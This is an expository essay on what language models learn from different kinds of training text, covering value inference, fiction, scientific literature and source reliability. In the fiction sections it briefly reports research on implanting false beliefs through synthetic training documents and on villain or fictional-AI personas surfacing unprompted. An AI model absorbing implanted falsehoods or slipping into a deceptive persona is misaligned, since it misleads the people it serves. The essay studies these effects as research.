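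Language models can also answer one way when asked directly and choose another way in a task, as Trhlik and colleagues found with choices between countries. The models may have learned what video scripts or news articles tend to contain, so this finding doesn't show that they learned the inconsistency from people. Some preferences do persist when models aren't asked about them directly, as the coin-flip experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

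### One behaviour, many possible goals

Even an observer who could see everything a person does, and predict what they would do in any situation, could not tell from this alone what the person wants. People with different goals can behave the same way if they also reason differently. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a mathematical version of this familiar point.

A person's policy, π, is their complete pattern of behaviour. It assigns an action to every situation. A reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation to represent how much the person values it. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and is trying to infer R.

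Any goals R are compatible with any observed behavior π, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs π. For example, the behavior of a parent who works until seven every evening is compatible with any goals.

| Goal | Way of deciding | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| A successful career | Chooses well | Find a nursery with longer hours |
| Time with the child | Keeps underestimating the work | Help the parent leave earlier |
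| Doing exactly what the parent does now | Takes the best immediate action | Change nothing |
| None | Does this regardless | Nothing |
| A ruined career | Always picks the action that serves the goal worst | Get the parent fired |

The last row is the most troublesome, though it looks silly. Any planner p has an opposite, −p, that treats every goal as its reverse, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. A person who pursues R perfectly behaves the same in every situation as a person who wants −R but works perfectly against it, so we can never tell them apart by observing more.

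People usually resolve such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding little more than two minus signs turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), so the two pairs are about equally simple. One can construct the pairs in the third and fourth rows directly from π, and every compatible pair must contain enough information to produce π, so no pair can be much simpler than these. Someone could rig a programming language to give the sensible pair the shortest program, but the result holds for any language in which these basic operations are short.

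They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that any sensible account of a person has to specify each bias in detail, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem doesn't depend on it, because a tie between R and −R is already a problem.

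Written statements help to break the tie. If the parent writes "I keep missing bedtime and I hate it", most readers will settle on the second row. But writing that sentence is also behaviour, and a parent who cares only about work might write it to seem loving. To count it as evidence, a reader has to assume something about sincerity. It is enough to assume that parents complain about missing bedtime more often when they mind it, and that the reader can recognise situations where this fails, such as a custody hearing. Text alone can't establish even this, because a population of consistent liars could have written the same words.

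In the essay *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers training a machine to recognise lies from a database of labelled examples. The labels are also human statements, so the question of whom to trust remains. He also gives an example of how much people rely on a prior sense of what matters. In it, shoppers pay more after hearing a high random number, after a compliment from the seller, or after a compliment when the whole exchange will be broadcast. Although the shopper pays more in every case, he would call the first a bias, the last perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between.

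The result is less damaging for language models than it first appears. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, and infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Human writing is full of those assumptions. A model that predicts novels, court judgments and advice columns has to predict remarks like "she didn't mean it" and "he was only after the money", so it can learn how people usually separate goals from mistakes without having to work out the separation on its own. The result is still a serious obstacle for a machine that observes behaviour without such commentary. The remaining difficulty for language models is that people interpret behaviour differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically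 different ways.

### Counting endorsements

Even if every author were sincere, a model trained to predict their writing would learn how common each opinion is. In the previous section's hypothetical corpus, authors endorsed free childcare 69 percent of the time, but that doesn't establish whether childcare should be free.

How often a factual claim appears in text is some evidence of whether it is true. Gordon and Van Durme describe Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text. Knext found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, so the more common claim was the correct one. But when people rated 480 of Knext's claims, those found at least twice got better ratings than those found once, and further repetition made almost no difference.

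The reliability of a majority opinion depends on where the individual opinions come from. Suppose 101 writers answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be wrong about 98 percent of the time, and if they all copied one source, the majority is only as reliable as that source. Knowing which case applies requires a check on the writers other than more of their opinions. Astronomers have such checks, but people disagree about whether moral questions have any, and a larger corpus does not supply one. Most of what people had printed by 1700 presumably took slavery for granted or didn't mention it, and a model that took the majority view from that corpus would have learned to accept slavery.

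Armstrong and Mindermann link their result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. Counting endorsements might be the right method if morality is whatever a community endorses, but that is a contested moral theory that counting can't establish. The theory would also require a survey of the community, and a corpus gives more weight to people who write more.

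Text can still help with moral questions, because it contains reasons as well as verdicts. The pre-1700 corpus would also contain the golden rule, and arguments based on it that their writers didn't apply to slaves. A model trained on that corpus could in principle detect the inconsistency. Deciding whether to reject the rule or slavery is again a moral judgement, and the training loss rewards the better choice only if later authors in the corpus made it.

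### Words without a world

The most general objection is that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish the form of language, such as the letters on a page, from its meaning, which connects the form to what a speaker wants to communicate and to things outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn ...".

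Bender and Koller's best-known illustration concerns two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting what each person will say, and eventually it starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the other person describes a coconut catapult or asks what to do about an approaching bear, Bender and Koller hold that the octopus will fail, because it doesn't know what coconuts or bears are and can't work out how to respond to a new situation.

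The argument depends partly on how "meaning" is defined. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts it if "meaning" refers to the relation between language and an external reality, but notes that the argument then predicts nothing about tasks that take place entirely in language. One such task is judging whether a sour apple is more pleasant than a sour laundry capsule, and text embeddings did fairly well at it. The bear example does make a prediction, but today's chatbots are a poor test of it. They readily give advice about bears, but their training text included a great deal of such advice, which the octopus had not seen, and many of them were also trained on images.

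Another reply is that a model may represent the world without having seen it if its internal arrangement of concepts matches the arrangement of things in the world, much as a map matches a city. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained separately, on different kinds of data, arrive at similar arrangements, and concludes that this weakens the claim that meaning requires sensory experience. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) attributes a version of this reply to Søgaard and sets out the problem it has to overcome, which is that a text-only model lacks the right causal connection to the things that words refer to. A matching structure may also be ambiguous. A perfectly symmetrical map fits its city just as well upside down, and a scale of values can have much the same structure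 when reversed, which is again the problem of R and −R. Real concepts are much less symmetrical, and text describes pain and pleasure in very different terms, so this ambiguity may seldom matter in practice.

*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) uses a lecture and activity for students to challenge the argument. The title suggests that a preference for simple explanations could help the octopus. With enough messages about storms, boats and coconuts, the simplest way to predict the next one may be to assume islands where these things exist. A preference for simplicity might therefore help a learner infer a world from text, even though it cannot help an observer infer people's goals from their behavior.

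The most recent version of the dispute is more about what speakers mean than about the objects their words refer to. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) accepts that the statistics of text reveal a remarkable amount about form and even about meaning, but asks what any system could infer about what speakers intend to say, however much text it had. For values, this is probably the more important question. "We must have lunch sometime" may be an invitation or a polite way to end a conversation. Sometimes a later message shows whether lunch took place, and a model can learn from that. But people who have understood each other usually have no reason to write down what they meant.

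## What does a model learn from fiction?

Novelists often write down what people leave unsaid. A narrator can report that a woman said "We must have lunch sometime" while hoping never to see her friend again. Her emails to the friend would probably not reveal this. Fiction could therefore give a model information about motives and feelings that other writing lacks. However, its events are invented, and most of its characters are in trouble.

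### How novels got into training data

Early language models were trained on self-published novels in large part because these were easy to obtain. Researchers built BookCorpus, the first influential collection of novels used to train language models, to match film dialogue with the corresponding passages in books. They downloaded free books of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords, a website for self-published e-books. OpenAI then trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus. Google used it together with Wikipedia to train BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides of them.

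*Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) calls the presence of novels in these corpora a "striking historical accident". BookCorpus was attractive partly because it contained whole texts with their sentences in order. Roland and So describe a common, mostly unexamined belief among engineers that the language of fiction is rich enough to cover all kinds of social situations. Novels remained in later corpora. Roland and So cite the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in Meta's LLaMA training set were fiction.

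BookCorpus is a poor sample of literature, as Bandy and Vincent (2021) showed in an audit, *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. Its makers reported 11,038 books, but only 7,185 were unique, about 2 percent of what the self-publishing site Smashwords had published by then. Counting duplicates, romance made up 26.1 percent of the collection and fantasy 13.6 percent. The vampire category had 600 books, and the "literature" category had 330. Bandy and Vincent suggest that romance dominates because it sells well in self-publishing. One romance in the collection is tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on Smashwords. They point out that users of a model trained on such a book, unlike people who choose to read it, don't know what it contains.

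OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data, so in *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested which novels the model had memorized. They took 100 short passages from each of 571 novels, hid the one name in each passage and asked GPT-4 to supply it. One of the researchers tried the same task without looking anything up and got none right.

| Novels | Names that GPT-4 supplied correctly |
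|---|---|
| Published before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Horror | 5.4% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Romance | 2.9% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% |
| English-language novels from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

When asked to fill in names removed from passages of fiction, GPT-4 got 98 percent right for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76 percent for the first Harry Potter book. Its scores were higher for books whose exact wording appears more often on the web, with a rank correlation of 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. Much of the copyrighted text online consisted of excerpts on review sites and in study guides, so school reading lists may influence which novels a model memorises best. The well-memorised books also affected its answers about others. When GPT-4 guessed a name wrongly, it was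 about four times as likely to pick one typical of a well-memorised novel as one typical of a novel it had hardly memorised.

This test detects memorised wording, but a model can learn from a novel without memorising it, so a low score doesn't show that the novel had no influence. Chang and colleagues did not examine how the values in memorised books affect a model's behaviour, and they call any discussion of that effect speculative.

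### What novels add to an encyclopedia

Roland and So tested the effect of fiction by training two BERT models with identical settings on 2 billion words each. One was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, roughly the proportions in the original BERT's training data.

They first hid words one at a time in 100,000 passages from Wikipedia articles that neither model had seen. The Wikipedia-only model guessed 65 percent of them correctly and the mixed model 63 percent, as one would expect from training text that was closer to the test. However, the mixed model did consistently better on a couple of dozen words, even though these too came from Wikipedia. They included:

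- pronouns such as "you", "she", "him" and "them"
- "know", "want" and "eyes"
- "say", "asks", "what" and "how"
- "could" and "would"
- "something", "anything" and "nothing"

A few others, such as "scorer" and the pound sign, have no obvious connection with novels. The words on which the mixed model did worst by comparison included the first names "michelle" and "ronnie". Roland and So think this contrast is important. A name in an encyclopedia usually refers to a real person outside the text, while a pronoun refers to somebody the text has already introduced. They interpret it to mean that novels taught the model to keep track of a person through a text.

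Roland and So then had each model generate sentences and examined a sample of fifty. About half of the Wikipedia-only model's sentences read like the work of a "gentleman scientist" interested in government and nature, and the rest like a database of pop songs and sports results. About half of the mixed model's sentences included dialogue, and another quarter described what characters did or felt. In one sentence, a speaker interrupts another to ask, "wait. our man died?" Roland and So point out that the speaker is revising a belief mid-conversation.

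In the last test, both models predicted hidden words in 50,000 passages from unseen novels. The mixed model got 66 percent right and the Wikipedia-only model 54 percent. Training on novels improved prediction by about 1.03 bits per word, roughly doubling the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct word. Roland and So then read the passages with the largest gains, one from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point or climax. In one romance, a woman in a hospital bed sees her visitor clench his jaw and infers that he wants to argue. Learning how people read one another's intentions from their faces could help a model predict such a passage.

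Roland and So conclude that fiction mainly teaches language models to produce plausible people who don't exist. This fits the persona account well. But their experiment compares fiction only with Wikipedia, which contains hardly any conversation. Forum threads, interviews and letters are also full of "you", "know" and "want", and might teach much the same thing. The training and test novels also came from the same website, Smashwords, so the frequent scenes between a man and a woman that Roland and So noticed may reflect the amount of romance on that site more than fiction in general. To find out what fiction itself contributes, one would have to replace the novels with the same amount of factual writing about people, such as memoirs.

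### Adding fiction to a Norwegian model

A much larger experiment did compare fiction with other kinds of writing. Norwegian publishers and authors wanted compensation if developers trained models on their work, and the government asked the National Library to measure how much that work contributes. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40 billion words of web pages, public-domain books and other text outside the publishers' control. They then trained copies of it for 10,000 more steps, each on a different selection of the publishers' material, and tested every copy on 28 tasks grouped into nine skills.

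Fiction lowered the total score by 1.40 percent, while newspapers raised it by 6.37 percent and non-fiction books by 3.22 percent. Newspapers and non-fiction books together raised it by 6.52 percent. The results for individual skills, each scored from 0 to 100, are more complicated.

| Skill | Before | With fiction | With non-fiction books | With newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether reviews are favourable | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
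| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
| Summarising | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 52.9 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 |

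The whole advantage of non-fiction books over the original model comes from the Norwegian-language tasks, which test commas, grammatical corrections and idioms. Without those tasks, non-fiction would leave the total score almost unchanged, newspapers would raise it by less than 2 percent, and fiction would still lower it by about 2 percent. Several of the losses from fiction also occurred with the other kinds of text. All three kinds lowered scores for reading comprehension and summarising, which suggests that further training on any narrow selection harms these skills. Newspapers lowered the score for fairness and truthfulness as much as fiction did, so that loss is poor evidence that fiction makes a model less truthful.

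The comparison also puts fiction at a disadvantage. The fiction contained 5.3 billion words and the non-fiction books 12.4 billion, but each copy of the model trained for the same number of steps, so the fiction was repeated more than twice as often. De la Rosa and colleagues describe fiction as the only addition that lowered the total. But their detailed scores show that translated books also lowered it, by about 1 percent, possibly because many of them were novels.

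None of the 28 tasks tests whether a model can tell why a character lied or whether a friend has reason to feel betrayed, though one would expect novels to help most with such questions. The closest is a multiple-choice test of common sense, on which models trained on fiction scored slightly higher than those trained on non-fiction or newspapers, by margins small enough to be noise. The experiment shows that fiction contributes little to the tasks developers usually measure, but it doesn't show what fiction contributes to a model's understanding of people. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language.

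Fiction clearly did best on variation and readability, a measure of how little a model repeats itself and how long its words and sentences are. Post-training may undo some of this. All four Norwegian models that de la Rosa and colleagues trained to follow instructions scored slightly lower on this measure afterwards. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue human-written stories before post-training and after each stage of it. Post-training made the continuations less varied in theme, emotion and language. The gap between model and human writing was largest for stories from *The New Yorker*.

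### Stories as lessons in conduct

Before language models made it a by-product of training, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed using stories to teach machines how to behave, in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016). *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) summarises their argument that stories necessarily reflect the culture that produced them and so implicitly contain its values. Riedl and Harrison collected stories from crowdworkers and combined them into a plot graph, which shows the usual order of events in a familiar situation. In stories about restaurants, for example, customers nearly always pay before they leave. A machine could learn from this pattern to pay, even though no story stated the rule. The 2017 paper also objects that stories may lack the detail needed for complicated behaviour such as driving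 a car.

Stories have some advantages over a list of rules, because they can show what a character wanted, what else she could have done, and who suffered from her choice. But stories very rarely state their norms outright, as *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) notes. That project therefore used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus improperly, so the characters' names work as labels. A classifier trained on the comic could also judge descriptions of behaviour from other sources without further training. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) used this classifier to steer software agents towards acceptable actions. It also notes that Gallant is a model child only by the standards of Western society when the comic appeared. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*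 (2025) added the task of identifying which social principle a character follows or breaks.

Novels don't usually label characters as good or bad examples, so readers work out whom to admire from the narrator's tone, the other characters' reactions and the ending. A model has to do the same, and these clues can mislead it. Detective novels nearly always end with the culprit exposed, so a model that learned about consequences from them would overestimate how often murderers are caught. Plots also favour conflict, as seen in the passages that Roland and So examined, so fiction, like news reports, underrepresents ordinary decency.

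Good writers also make their villains persuasive. A villain's lies have to convince the other characters, and sometimes the reader, so a model that predicts them well has learned how a skilful liar talks. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, observe that fiction often depends on deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narration, which developers train assistants to avoid. They work for a company that builds a model for writing novels, so they have an interest in presenting ordinary assistants as unsuited to it, but the conflict is real. On the persona account, learning to write a villain does not turn the assistant into one, and the same knowledge could help a model recognise manipulation. The danger is that a prompt might bring out the villain when nobody asked for a story. (Fictional AI characters carry an additional risk, because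 a model may treat them as descriptions of its own role.)

### Keeping invented events apart from real ones

A language model that learned from novels as it learns from news reports would learn that vampires exist. But the wording of fiction usually distinguishes it from non-fiction. In *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, Piper and Zhou (2024) trained classifiers to separate the two. On contemporary books, their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means that it found all the fiction and mislabeled no non-fiction. Another classifier scored 0.80 from a single sentence and 0.90 from five. Fiction contains more words for body parts, perception and touch. A language model could use such cues to infer that a text is made up, much as it infers an author's politics from a phrase like "taxpayers' money".

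The cues that mark a text as fiction depend on convention. Piper and Zhou asked GPT-4 for made-up stories with many historical dates, social groups instead of individual characters, and no descriptions of anyone's body. A classifier trained on pages from contemporary books recognised none of these as fiction, while one trained on folk tales recognised nearly all of them.

When asked directly, models distinguish well-known fictional things from real ones very well. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) pairs each fictional thing with a real one of the same type, such as a river with a river, and compares the probabilities that a model gives to "real" and "fictional" as the next word. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.994 that the real things were real and 0.002 that the well-known fictional ones were. The gap stayed about as large after the model was trained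 further on confidently written documents about things that don't exist.

The best-known fictional people and places are easy for a model to recognise as invented, because reviews and encyclopedias repeatedly identify them as fictional. But a model might know that Sherlock Holmes never lived and still take its idea of how often witnesses break down in court from courtroom dramas. Many statements about fiction also can't simply be classed as true or false. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) puts statements about invented cities, drugs and words in a third category, neither true nor false, because a model may recognise them even though they describe nothing real.

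A model can learn a text's content as fact even when it recognises that the text is false. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models believe implanted facts, trained models on documents containing false claims. Some of the documents began with a warning that they were synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The models easily identified these documents as unreliable when asked, but training on them still increased belief in the claims, though less than training without the warning. Training did not implant the beliefs effectively when the text instead told the model to pretend that the claims were true.

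Reading a novel is closer to pretending than to reading a document with a disclaimer, which gives some reason to hope that models don't simply absorb plots as facts. But the researchers gave an explicit instruction to pretend, and their documents were not novels. A novel written as a memoir contains no such instruction and may also lack many of the usual cues that its events are invented.

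## What does a model learn from scientific and other factual writing?

Court transcripts and legal research could correct mistakes that a model learned about trials from courtroom dramas. Factual writing supplies much that stories lack, such as how many parents use a nursery, which parents have a legal right to a place, and what happened in towns that abolished the fees. It can also correct some reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme used official statistics to show that word counts exaggerate the danger of flying, and those statistics are also available as text.

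A model could memorise much of this without being able to apply it to anything new. Predicting the result of a study it has never seen is a harder test.

### Predicting unseen results

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built such a test from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract that kept the background and methods but changed the finding, for instance by changing "increases" to "decreases". The researchers computed each model's perplexity on both versions, where perplexity is e raised to the power of the training loss L on that text, and took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. On average, the 15 models chose the real abstract 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent for the 171 human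 experts. Counting only the people with the most expertise on each item raised the human figure to 66.2 percent.

The models might have seen the test abstracts in training, so Luo and colleagues compared how predictable each passage was for a model with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A memorised passage is easy for the model to predict but hard to compress. The test abstracts showed no signs of memorisation, unlike the Gettysburg Address. But most articles that were certainly in some models' training text showed none either, so the check can't rule out that the models had seen the abstracts. Better evidence is that a small model also beat the experts after the team trained it from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test items.

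The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have used the background and methods as well as any awkward wording in those sentences. The chat versions scored a few points lower than the base versions, which suggests that the ability comes from pretraining.

It is less clear what kind of knowledge this is. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on the test, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners whether or not the input looks like human language. The items that were difficult for the models also differed from those that were difficult for the experts. The correct answer is always whatever the journal printed, so a model could gain points by learning what journals tend to publish as well as by learning about brains.

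Experiments on people are closer to questions of value. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary respondents, along with the messages and questions from an experiment, and asked how such people would answer. The predicted effect of a message was the average simulated answer with the message minus the average without it. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as high as that of human forecasts.

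The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the time its training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain it. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to that of expert forecasters. GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. Human forecasters overestimate them too, as the German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* (2026).

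Other tests give mixed results. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), predictions for one large study of emotions and gender correlated with the results at 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 experts, but only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Models are least able to memorise studies that have never been online. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas for prompting methods and their baselines, which expert researchers had spent about 103 hours per idea testing. The system picked the winner in 21 of the 33 comparisons (63.6 percent), and coin tosses would do at least as well about 8 percent of the time.

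Models have particular trouble with the difference between what people say and what they do. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small commercial models simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's correlation rose to 0.75 when the prompt had it reason from a psychological theory that connects values to behaviour. When Li and Ji rewrote a message to argue the opposite, the predicted attitudes generally shifted in the right direction, but the predicted behaviour followed no consistent pattern.

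A plausible reason is that written accounts explain people's actions by their beliefs far more often than they mention beliefs that didn't lead to action. But the theory in the prompt doesn't fully explain the errors, because the same prompt gave the most accurate estimates of the messages' effects overall.

### The studies that nobody published

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) used language models in place of participants in published psychology and management experiments. Where the original study had found no main effect, the simulated participants produced a statistically significant one (roughly, one so large that chance alone would seldom produce it) in 68 to 83 percent of cases. The simulated effects were also two to three times as large as the originals.

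The scientific record also favors positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues between ordinary psychology papers and Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Positive results appeared in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study by Franco and colleagues in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up, so much of the loss of null results happens before a journal sees anything.

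Suppose that free childcare raises mothers' employment by 2 percentage points. Ten teams measure this in ten towns, with studies of equal size, and get −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 points. The average matches the true effect of 2 points. If the studies are so small that only estimates of about 4 points or more are statistically significant, three teams have a significant positive result.

| Studies in print | Average estimate | Share with a clear positive result |
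|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2.0 points | 30% |
| The three clear results and the study that found 1 point | 3.5 points | 75% |
| Only the three clear results | 4.3 points | 100% |

Although no team has made a mistake or lied, a town council that relies on the last row will expect 43 more mothers in work for every thousand, when the true figure is 20. A larger literature selected for publication in the same way would only make the wrong figure look better established. More generally, if every clear result is published and each of the others has a probability p of being published, the expected published average is roughly (13 + 7p)/(3 + 7p) more mothers in work per hundred, which equals the true value only when p is 1.

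Chauhan proposes measuring this distortion by the "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. If 92 percent of psychology papers claim success and 36 percent of findings replicate, the gap is 0.56. This figure is rough, because a failed replication does not prove a finding false. Chauhan also calculates that a system of AI tools that retrieves papers, summarises them and evaluates the result could amplify the distortion 2.18 times, but he multiplies three factors that he chose rather than measured in such a system.

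It is unclear how much of the models' overestimation comes from the literature. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that simulated participants give answers that are too similar, which distorts statistical tests and measures of effect size. This similarity could produce many of the spurious effects that Cui, Li and Zhou found, even if the model had learned from a perfect research record. A direct test would be to train two models on the same research, adding the missing null results for only one, and compare their predictions.

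### Broader claims than the evidence supports

Even when a published finding is right, a model may restate it too broadly. "The course helped the 200 parents in this trial" easily becomes "parenting courses help", which sounds like a fact about parents everywhere. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for such changes in 4,900 chatbot summaries. Chauhan gives the share that overgeneralised as 26 to 73 percent. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the chatbots' summaries as in summaries by people. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 10 percent of human summaries overgeneralised, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 35 percent of the chatbots' summaries did, which is 3.5 times as likely.

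Newer models tended to oversimplify findings more than older ones. Asking for accuracy also made the problem worse, according to *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, from the news service Scimex. The training text probably contributes, because press releases, textbooks and health websites state findings more broadly than the original papers. But post-training also rewards clear, useful answers, and a list of qualifications may not look very useful. The comparison between chatbots and people can't separate these causes.

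Researchers sometimes overstate their own results. Medical researchers call it "spin" when the abstract of a trial makes a treatment sound effective although the main result was null. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) tested 22 language models on such abstracts and found them more susceptible to spin than human readers. But the models could generally recognise spin when asked about it, and suitable prompts reduced its effect. So at least part of the problem is that models don't always apply this ability when they interpret an abstract.

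### Learning which sources to trust

A model can come to rely on some texts more than others, even though the training loss doesn't mark which sentences are true. One reason is that accurate texts tend to agree. Suppose that 60 documents correctly date a childcare law to 1996 and another 40 give wrong dates, all different. Learning "1996" helps the model predict 60 documents, while learning any one of the wrong dates helps with only one. The correct date also fits other things the model has to predict, such as who was minister at the time. If the 40 documents had all copied the same wrong date, the model would predict better by learning both dates, along with any cues to which kind of document it is continuing.

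Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that cues about reliability can affect how much a model learns from a text. They replaced the names of well-known people with random strings and trained a model on statements about which string stood for whom, together with questions and answers about these people. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, and only statements with the first tag agreed with the answers. The team then trained the model on new statements with the same tags but no questions. The model had learned which tag was reliable, and it made more use of the new statements that carried that tag.

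A document's domain name can help a model learn which web sources contain useful information. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, which recurred during training, mixed with a much larger amount of junk text. The junk sharply reduced how much useful information a model stored. Putting the source's domain name at the start of each document recovered much of the loss, even though the domains weren't labeled as good or bad.

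But a domain can be rich in learnable facts without being truthful. In that experiment, the useful text stood out because its facts recurred, and a website that consistently repeated the same falsehoods might stand out too. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the two tags could be checked against answers, but many claims in a real corpus can be checked only against other text.

The best-known evidence that models learn falsehoods from people comes from TruthfulQA, the set of questions with popular wrong answers. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the base model did only slightly better on this test than GPT-3.5, but improved greatly after post-training. This fits the result with "Professor Smith", since the base model had learned many of the right answers but needed something to elicit them. Today's assistants seldom repeat familiar misconceptions, but a high score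 on TruthfulQA is no longer good evidence of that. The questions have been online since 2021, and in 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right option in 79.6 percent of its multiple-choice items without using the question.

Popular misconceptions are in one respect an easy case for a language model, because people enjoy correcting them. Many web pages explain that humans use more than a tenth of their brains, but people rarely write pages correcting obscure errors, such as a result from seven unpublished childcare studies.

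Retracted papers fall in between, since the correction exists but often in a different document. The paper still has its journal's name, its statistics and its confidently worded abstract. Chauhan notes that the Retraction Watch database lists well over 50,000 retractions and that researchers often keep citing retracted papers approvingly. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Mike Thelwall and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini assess the quality of 217 prominent papers that had been retracted or had raised serious concerns. It assessed each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. When Thelwall and colleagues asked whether claims from retracted papers were true, the model leaned towards yes about two-thirds of the time.

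GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and a model with web search might find the notices, but only if something prompts it to search. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. A large replication in 2016 found little support for the theory, but a system that retrieved only the earlier papers would find consistently positive results and might recommend a self-control programme based on them.

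### Values in factual writing

Even with a complete and accurate record, the council could not decide from the facts alone whether to make childcare free, because people who accept the same figures can weigh them differently. But it can use the research to reject some arguments, such as a claim that nobody would take a job if childcare were free, and to see what it would give up with either choice.

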